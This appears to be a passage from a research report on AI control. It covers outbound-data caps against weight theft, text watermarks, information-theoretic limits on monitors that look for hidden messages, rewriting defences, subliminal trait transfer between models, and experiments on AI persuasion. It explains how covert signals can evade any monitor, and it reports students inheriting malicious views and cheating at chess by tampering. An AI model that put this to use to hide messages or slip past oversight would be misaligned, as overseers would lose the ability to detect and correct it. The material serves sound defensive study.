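The guarantee gets weaker as *S* shrinks. Developers can build smaller models, and a thief can compress a large one, especially if a somewhat worse copy is acceptable. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size cuts the time needed to remove them from 1,000 days to 250, and compressing them to a tenth cuts it to 100. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compression as a serious threat for this reason, but still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

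A defender can respond by lowering *R* in the same proportion, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks organisations to set limits according to model size. But the cap also restricts legitimate traffic. To keep a 100-gigabyte model safe for 1,000 days, the cap must fall to 100 megabytes a day, which allows about 8,700 conversations a day, far fewer than a popular service needs.

| Cap per day | Time to remove 1 terabyte | Time if compressed to 250 gigabytes | Conversations of 1,900 words that fit in a day |
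|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 250 days | 87,000 |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 25 days | 870,000 |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 2.5 days | 8.7 million |
| 1 terabyte | 1 day | 6 hours | 87 million |

In the bottom row, the text the service sends out in a day is as large as the weights, so the cap on its own gives almost no protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bases its rule on the assumption that a model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and it requires other controls when it isn't.

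Most replies to this objection propose ways to reduce the honest traffic. A developer can move systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary, or process results there and send out only what someone needs. The developer can also compress the answers. Ordinary language compresses very well, and weights are generally harder to compress, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* recommends compression to allow stricter caps. Compression slows theft only if the developer also lowers the cap. If answers shrink to a tenth of their size and the cap falls to a tenth as well, stealing the weights takes ten times as long.

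The paper also sketches a more radical arrangement in which the most capable model has the tightest limit and never writes to customers. A weaker model serves them and sends questions to the stronger one, which answers each in a few bits. This would cut the strongest model's legitimate traffic to almost nothing, which makes it the most promising of these ideas for a company whose customers mainly want text. It would not prevent harms that need only a few bits, such as the leaked diagnosis or credit decision in Schroeder de Witt's argument.

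*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends requiring every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request, so that a compromised server cannot send data unprompted. A company can also divide its service among several data centres, each with a lower cap on outbound data. A thief who has broken into one centre is then limited to that centre's rate, though a thief inside all of them can still use their combined rate.

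None of these replies helps with data that leaves by a route the cap does not meter.

### The limits in 2026

The outbound limits were still in place in 2026, when Anthropic's February risk report listed them first among ten notable security controls. They were also among the ten controls in the August report, according to the commentary on it, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the limits have known exceptions. There are good reasons not to publish a list of weak points, but the public cannot calculate the guarantee because it has the formula and neither of the numbers that go into it.

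Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. The protections do not cover states that use new methods of attack, or insiders with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's version history that it widened the exclusion of insiders in May 2025, the same month it announced the limits. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A hard cap in principle works equally well against everyone, but the excluded attackers are the ones most likely to be able to change it.

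Anthropic expects the pressure to steal its models' weights to increase, because theft becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as distillation.

Anthropic's public promises concern the overall level of protection, not limits on outbound data specifically. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it kept the names of the safety levels but dropped the lists of required controls that had defined them, which it had found too rigid. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says future protections will be at least as rigorous as the present ones, though the specific tools may change.

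The 2025 report suggested that Anthropic might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and described the outbound limits as a step in that direction. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mostly to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, but had put comparatively little work into the physical security to match. It now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". If those models serve customers, their answers will still have to leave the network, so Anthropic will still need to decide how many gigabytes a day to allow out.

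## Watermarks, the hidden signals that AI companies put in text

A cap on outbound data limits how much can leave a network, but any answer that leaves might carry a hidden message. Researchers can't easily study whether a monitor would find such messages, because the successful ones leave no evidence. Watermarks make this easier to study. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI company puts into its model's writing so it can later test whether a text came from that model.

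Watermarking resembles steganography, the hiding of messages, but is benign because the company announces the practice and the hidden pattern shows only that its model was probably involved. Readers without the company's secret key cannot see the pattern even if they inspect the text closely, so they have the same difficulty as a monitor searching for a covert message.

### How SynthID-Text works

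Google marks the answers of its chatbot Gemini with a method called SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, described and tested. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate piece of software picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only the pick:

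1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number that looks random to anyone without the key. This number determines a set of scores for every possible next token.
2. The software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament. The higher score wins each match, and the overall winner goes into the text.
3. To test a text later, someone with the key recalculates the scores of its tokens and takes the average. Marked text tends to have a higher average, because high-scoring tokens won the tournaments.

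Claude's text carries a version of the same watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves seem just as random to the players, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out that the moves came from pi.

The method works only at tokens where the model has several plausible options. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one sensible continuation, so the tournament has no effect. The mark is therefore weak in code, dense factual passages and human writing that the model has only proofread. According to Dathathri and colleagues, larger and more advanced models also tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, which leaves less room for a mark.

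The test also needs a fairly long text. Suppose each token agrees with the key 60% of the time in marked text and 50% of the time in unmarked text. In 25 tokens, we would expect 15 agreements if the text is marked and 12.5 if it isn't, but chance typically moves the count by about 2.5, so the test is close to useless. In 400 tokens, we would expect 240 agreements if the text is marked and 200 if it isn't, and chance typically moves the count by only about 10.

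### Whether the mark makes text worse

Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the marked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test with a different model, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality.

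These are good tests of quality but weak evidence that the watermark is hard to find, because the users were judging whether an answer was helpful and nobody had asked them to look for a watermark.

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, some critics argued that any method that influences word choice must make the writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI output. Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts, below a threshold of 200 tokens (about 150 words).

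In the version that Google uses, any given response is exactly as likely with the watermark as without it, averaged over all possible keys. Critics therefore have little to object to when they compare single answers. They have a stronger case about variety, because Dathathri and colleagues found that the watermarked model's answers differ somewhat less from one another.

### The duty to mark AI output

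Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the duty now covers them too. The marks need to be effective and reliable only as far as is technically feasible.

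The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* is a voluntary guide to compliance, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. Organisations that use AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

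According to the law firm PLMJ, the code counts watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable methods and restricts access to specialists. Anthropic currently lets regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other groups test text for Claude's mark, but not the general public (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). The test cannot prove who wrote a text. Claude's mark may be present because Claude translated or proofread the text, or because someone forged the mark, which Dathathri and colleagues list as a known weakness of such methods. The test may also miss AI-written text that is too short, heavily edited or the work of another company's model. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, reported that OpenAI was marking images and audio in October but had given no date for text.

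California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August. It requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. In August the act did not apply to text and covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). A later law, SB 1000, removed the user threshold on 30 September, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports. Morgan Lewis' summary of the main changes in the pending bill did not include an extension to text.

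### Cachin's definition

An inspector with Anthropic's key can find Claude's watermark in a few hundred words of ordinary prose. A monitor checking whether an AI system is sending messages to an unknown receiver has no such key, so its ability to detect them depends on how closely text with a hidden message resembles text without one.

Cryptographers often picture the monitor as a prison warden who reads every letter between two prisoners, and who will stop any letter that seems to contain a secret. Christian Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998), measured how well such a secret is hidden by comparing two probability distributions. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary letter has the text *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that a letter with a hidden message has that text. The relative entropy between the two is

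*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over every possible text. *D* is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as they diverge. Cachin called a way of hiding messages ε-secure if *D* is at most ε, and perfectly secure if *D* is zero. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that ordinary letters end with "Regards" half the time and "Best wishes" the other half. Letters with a hidden message end with "Regards" 60% of the time and are otherwise just like the rest. Then

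*D* = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.02.

The formula depends only on how often each text occurs, not on what the words mean or how skilled the warden is.

### How often any monitor must be wrong

Whatever its method, a monitor in effect divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes. Call the flagged set *A*. The false alarm rate α is the share of ordinary texts that fall in *A*, which is *P*(*A*). The miss rate β is the share of message-carrying texts that fall outside *A*, which is 1 − *Q*(*A*). Adding the two gives

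α + β = 1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)).

To make few errors, the monitor needs a set that is much more common among texts with messages than among ordinary ones. The largest difference that any set can offer is called the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(*D*/2). So if *D* is at most ε,

α + β ≥ 1 − √(ε/2).

A monitor that makes some of its decisions by chance does no better, because its error rates are averages over sets like *A*.

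With ε = 0.02, the square root is 0.1, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.9. For a monitor that flags texts at random, they sum to exactly 1. In the letter example, the warden's best rule is to stop every letter that ends with "Regards". This rule gives 50% false alarms and 40% misses, a sum of 0.9, so the bound is very nearly exact here.

Few operators could tolerate false alarms on half of all ordinary texts. If they accept them on 1%, the monitor must miss at least 89% of the texts that carry a message. If one text in a hundred carries a message, a flag from the best monitor the bound allows raises the probability that a text holds one from 1% to 10%, which might justify a closer investigation. When the monitor passes a text, the probability falls only from 1% to 0.9%, so a pass is almost no evidence that the text is clean.

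The bound holds even for a monitor that has unlimited computing power and complete information about both distributions. Real monitors have less information. For instance, if an AI system has been hiding messages in its output from the start, its past output doesn't show what its ordinary text would look like.

A monitor does better if it can judge many texts together. The relative entropies of independent texts add up, so if ε = 0.02 for each text, the total for *n* texts is 0.02 × *n*. The table assumes that either all the texts carry messages or none do.

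| Texts examined together | Total relative entropy | Lowest possible sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 |

A bound of zero means only that this inequality no longer rules out a perfect monitor. With 100 letters, the warden could raise the alarm whenever more than 55 end with "Regards". This rule gives about 14% false alarms and 18% misses, far better than anything possible with one letter.

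The prisoners can respond by writing less often or by changing their habits less in each letter. To keep the lowest possible sum at 0.9 over 100 letters, they would have to cut ε to 0.0002 per letter. Inspection can therefore force a careful sender to send hidden information slowly, even if no single text reveals the sender. It also catches careless senders, whose messages change the text so much that the bound doesn't protect them.

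### Marks that cannot be found without the key

SynthID-Text meets Cachin's strictest standard, in which *D* is zero, for an observer who sees only one response and does not have the key. If the key-generated numbers are treated as truly random, a single response has the same probability with or without the mark, averaged over keys. The error rates then sum to at least 1, so the best monitor does no better than guessing. But Google marks many responses, which slightly reduces the variety among them, and an observer who collects enough responses might detect this.

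*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, constructs a watermark and proves that no feasible computation can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one without the key. This holds even if an observer sends many prompts and chooses each one based on the earlier answers. Someone with the key can still detect the mark, provided that the text is unpredictable enough.

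The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate easily but cannot feasibly reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is thought to be an example, because recovering the primes from the product takes far longer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, so a defender would be unwise to rely on the assumption being false.

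The result is weaker than Cachin's perfect security in one respect, because it assumes the observer has limited computing power. An observer without that limit could try every key until one revealed the mark. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so this makes no practical difference.

The theorem means that defenders can't count on better analysis to eventually show whether a text contains a signal. A monitor could examine any practical number of answers with the best software available and find no signal, but that wouldn't prove there isn't one.

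Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that undetectable signals are possible, not that AI systems are already sending them. In the proof, the software that picks the tokens holds the key and makes the mark. To do the same, an AI system would have to control its own word choices very precisely and share a secret or a convention with the receiver. Evidence of how likely a particular system is to produce such a signal has to come from experiments with actual systems, and experimenters can only count the signals they have some way to recognise.

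### Rewriting as a defence

A defender may be able to destroy a hidden signal without detecting it. A trusted person or program restates each text in new words, and only the new version leaves the monitored boundary.

The best theoretical support for this defence comes from *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023). In this paper, a watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two main assumptions. The first is that the person removing the mark can judge how good a text is as a response to the prompt. The second is that they can make small random changes that preserve the quality often enough and can lead, step by step, from any good response to any other.

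In the proof, the attacker starts with a marked text, makes a small change, keeps it if the text is still good, and repeats this many times. The attacker doesn't need the key for any of this. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good responses and retains almost no trace of the original. A useful detector must rarely flag unmarked text, so it will rarely flag this text either.

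Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three existing text watermarks and removed all three with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. That would help a defender who wants to remove hidden signals, though it is discouraging for regulators who want watermarks to last.

The rewriting has to be thorough to remove a hidden signal. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing, but not a rewrite that replaces every word. Cryptographers have proved, again assuming one-way functions exist, that hidden messages can survive a warden who makes only limited changes to the letters that carry them. A defender who swaps a few synonyms in each answer might therefore achieve very little.

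Thorough rewriting introduces errors. If the rewriter changes the meaning of one sentence in 200, a 40-sentence report has an 18% chance of containing at least one such change (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). That risk might be acceptable for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but hardly for one that drafts contracts or summarises medical records. In computer code, a rewriter could safely replace comments and variable names, but it would have to preserve anything that affects what the program does.

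A less obvious problem is that the attacker in the proof only needs a good response, which doesn't have to be the same response. If a model recommends one history of Rome, the attacker's text might recommend another. A defender normally wants to pass on the system's answer, so the rewriter has to keep the title, but the choice of title could itself be the signal. The more of the content a rewriter preserves, the more of a hidden message can survive.

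This trade-off makes it possible to guarantee a limit on capacity. Suppose one program reduces each answer to one of 1,024 permitted contents, and a second, trusted program writes a fresh text from that content without seeing the original. The new text can then carry at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits from the AI system, however cleverly the system hides them. If the time at which the answer arrives also carries information, the total can exceed 10 bits. This method applies Lampson's fixed list of prices to prose, and like any capacity limit, it does little to protect very short secrets.

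The arrangement also depends on who does the rewriting. People are slow and expensive, so most operators would use a second AI model, which must not cooperate with the first or add signals of its own. A copy of the first model would be a doubtful choice, because related models can pass traits to one another through training data that seems to have nothing to do with those traits.

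## Traits that pass between models through filtered data

Developers now train many language models on text that other models wrote, as in distillation. If they distrust the model that wrote the text (the teacher), they can have a monitor remove anything objectionable before the new model (the student) learns from it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can pass from teacher to student despite such filtering, even when the data is unrelated to the trait. Unlike steganography, this does not require a sender who intends to hide a message.

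### Owls in lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning. Control students, trained on numbers from a model without the instruction, showed no comparable rise.

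A second experiment used a teacher trained to write insecure code, since such training is known to make models express malicious views on unrelated subjects. This time the filter also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The students gave malicious answers to open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Hughes's news report *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its headline from one student's marital advice.

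Inspecting the number lists one at a time tells an auditor almost nothing. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If that small advantage is real, it would add up over thousands of lists, so an auditor with comparison data from an unbiased copy of the teacher might notice that the two sets differ. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the difference carried a trait, or which one.

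Better tools may narrow this gap. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses the data to recover instructions reflecting the hidden trait. But filtering for bad content has worked poorly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a filter removed 15 to 20% of the training samples in one set-up, yet after three rounds of training the students were as misaligned as those trained on unfiltered data.

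### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core in a form that takes only a few lines:

1. Teacher and student both start with the weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step *d* towards the trait, so its weights become θ₀ + *d*.
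2. The step changes the teacher's outputs by approximately *Jd*. Here *J* is a table of how fast each output changes when each weight changes. The outputs can be about anything.
3. The student, still at θ₀, trains to close the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to how much the adjustment narrows the gap. The student's step is therefore *s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
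4. The product *d* · *s* measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It equals η|*Jd*|², which is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative.

If the teacher also took its step by gradient descent, *d* is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and any small movement along *d* strengthens the trait in the student as well.

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this happens. Its liking for owls is *a* + *b*, and the number it writes is 50 + 2*a*. The teacher and student both start with the two weights at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises each of its weights to 0.1, so its liking becomes 0.2 and its number 50.2. The student, which writes 50, is then trained to write 50.2. With η = 0.1, the first step of gradient descent raises its *a* by 0.1 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while *b* stays at 0 because it doesn't affect the number.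 The student's liking for owls therefore rises from 0 to 0.04, even though it was trained only on the number. After many more steps, *a* approaches 0.1, and the student ends up with half of the teacher's liking.

Suppose instead that the number is 50 + 2*a* − 2*b*. The teacher then still writes 50 after its training, and the student learns nothing, because *Jd* is zero. Something close to this can occur in practice. Zhang and Chen taught small image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students only on the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. The convolutional network, a common design, passed on almost none of the confusion, while a simpler network passed on about two-fifths.

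A student built differently might have a liking for owls equal to *b* − *a*. The training that raised *a* to 0.04 would then lower this student's liking to −0.04. The theorem does not cover this student because the student did not start as a copy of the teacher. In a large network, the starting weights largely determine which outputs move together, so the same training may affect a trait differently in a student with a different base model (the model from which fine-tuning starts).

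The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small network with ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the three meaningless outputs, on pictures of random noise. It then read real digits with 55% accuracy on average, where chance is 10%. At about 78% of the steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit reading. When they removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

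### Replications and a dispute about the cause

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in Alibaba's Qwen, but found a weaker version in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. Preferences for politicians passed especially well. Training Qwen on numbers from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump raised the rate at which it named him from 0.06% to about 78%. But students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

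Earlier in 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues had attributed the whole effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves compute in fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. In their experiments, the effect peaked at an intermediate adapter size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to using one learning rate for every adapter size. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapter transferred the trait best. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full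 training also transferred the preference strongly.

Feng and colleagues have the stronger case in this dispute. Their result means that training a trial student on a dataset can't reliably clear it, because the dataset can look harmless under one training recipe and transfer a trait under another. A dataset can also look harmless in a small sample. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues told a teacher to be evil and trained students on the numbers it generated. The students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control.

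Smaller datasets weaken the transfer of traits between models, but limiting how much information a dataset can hold could hardly prevent it. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers can hold about a million bits, and specifying a favourite animal takes only a few.

Test results also depend on how testers prompt the model. Nief and colleagues found that one student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test began with the standing instruction used in its training, and 12.9% of the time without it. The untrained model named the wolf 8.9% of the time, so a test without the instruction would have missed nearly all of the change.

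The traits in the original study were simple, a limitation its researchers acknowledged, according to Nature Asia. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more complicated traits between copies of one model. A teacher learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French to 23.5% of such questions and never to questions with men's names. In another experiment, the numbers came from a teacher that cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. All the students showed the traits less strongly than their teachers, but even a partly inherited conditional habit is worrying because ordinary tests may never include the condition that triggers it.

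In nearly all of this work, researchers deliberately implanted the trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that traits may transfer differently when they arise on their own.

### How much a different base model helps

Cloud and colleagues found that training a Qwen student on numbers from GPT-4.1 gave it no preference for owls. Transfer did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had built from the same starting weights. The obvious precaution is to identify the model that produced the data and train an unrelated model on it.

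Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this precaution most thoroughly, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained thousands of student models from two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, on numbers generated by teacher models that favored a target animal. In the table, a student counts as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. Gains are in percentage points over a matched control.

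| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median gain among those affected | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
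| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians are the relevant figures for accidental transfer, and they support the precaution. In Pythia, using a different model removed about 98% of the median gain, and far fewer students were affected. In OLMo, about a quarter of the median gain remained. The last column matters more for deliberate transfer, because someone who wanted the trait to pass could search for a favourable pair of models and favourable settings. A gain of 61 points between unrelated models is rare, but it shows that transfer does not require a shared start. Tang and colleagues add that the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed very long training, which also damaged the students' command of language.

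The precaution is less reliable when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which carry much more information than the words the teacher picks. With this training, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher made from the student's own base model. The transfer occurs partly because a bear-loving teacher gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions bears, and the student can copy that directly. When the researchers excluded animal names from the training signal, almost all of the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one disappeared.

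Traits can also pass through filtered prose. Feng and colleagues review experiments in which a teacher model was told to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering everyday requests. An AI judge that knew the target removed every answer in which it found a hint of it, but students from other model families still picked up the preference. Later investigators found that the remaining answers had kept faint traces of the preference, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading the data.

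Inspecting the data and changing the base model address different parts of the problem, so a developer is much better protected with both than with either alone. The signals that inspectors cannot read depend mostly on details of a particular model, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also concludes, and most of them fail to reach a student built on an unrelated base model. The traces that do cross between model families tend to have some meaning that a careful inspector could find.

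Some traits can still transfer when the data is filtered and the teacher and student are different models. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed every model name from its output and trained a Gemma student on the result. After 100,000 examples, the student ranked GPT first among the candidates for its own identity. They conclude that a mismatch between models may weaken transfer but is not "a reliable safeguard".

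### Records of where data came from

To avoid data from a related model, a developer needs a record of where the data came from, called its provenance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines provenance as covering who created the data, who has held it and whether it can be trusted. If the record is complete, the developer can exclude everything a suspect model wrote, which protects against this channel without requiring the developer to interpret the data.

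The record of a model's training has to include the models that rewrote its training text or scored its answers, as well as those that wrote the text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased existing text faithfully. Students trained on the paraphrases became about 18 points more likely to favour dolphins, even when the text contradicted that preference. A trusted rewriter, the proposed defence against hidden messages, can therefore leave its own traits in the text it cleans. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through the scores a judge model gives to a student's answers, though no case with a judge from another model family met the paper's criterion for transfer.

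A model can influence a dataset just by choosing what goes into it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* took its preference data from an existing collection and used the teacher only to choose which items to keep. The effects appeared in different student models. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They generated random numbers, calculated which ones would push a model away from a chosen animal, and left those out of the training data. Training on the remaining numbers changed the model's favourite animal. A useful record would therefore list each model that wrote, rewrote, scored or selected the data, and the rules for excluding data.

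Existing records fall well short of this. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), an audit of synthetic speech data, found that information about how items were generated was missing. Labels can also be wrong. Researchers released a set of Pythia models specifically so that others could study the effect of different initial weights, but Tang and colleagues discovered that the models' initial weights did not differ, so the team had to train replacements. A company that buys data from a supplier that may have used several undisclosed models has much less information to work with.

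## Experiments on how AI conversation changes what people do

Most of what AI systems write goes to people, not to other models in training. These readers are a channel because they can send money, sign a petition, change a patient's treatment or approve a piece of code. If nothing in the text reveals the resulting harm, that harm belongs to the unwatched share *u*.

Researchers have measured part of this channel by randomly assigning people to either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the conversation.

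### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to a person or to one of several leading AI models, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

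The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited about the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the statements they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

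| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive individual humans were in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

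The format favored the AI, because all the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in text they had prepared. A doctor the patient has known for years, or a salesperson in the same room, might do better.

### The throughput test

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half. The AI wrote 294 words per message and began almost at once. To find out how much of the AI's lead came from these differences, the researchers tried to help the debaters and, separately, to slow down the AI.

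Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which may be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

Slowing the AI worked much better. The researchers held it to an average of 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own figures before coaching. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

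This result matters for control because a limit on length and speed is a kind of capacity limit, and the study measured its effect on influence as well as on data flow.

Limiting the AI's text reduces its influence but does not eliminate it. The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, the slowed AI did about the same, and removing the limit added another 4.2 points. The limit therefore reduced the AI's effect by roughly 30%, while cutting its text by more than 80%. An unrestricted conversation contained about 1,900 words from the AI (6.5 exchanges at 294 words a message), compared with about 350 under the limit.

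Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the number of factual claims a persuader can fit in. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect when measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Judging by the two AI groups alone, halving the number of claims reduces the effect by about 2.6 points. If the pattern continued, cutting the claims from 12 to 6 would still leave the AI with an effect of about 7 points, more than random laypeople achieved.

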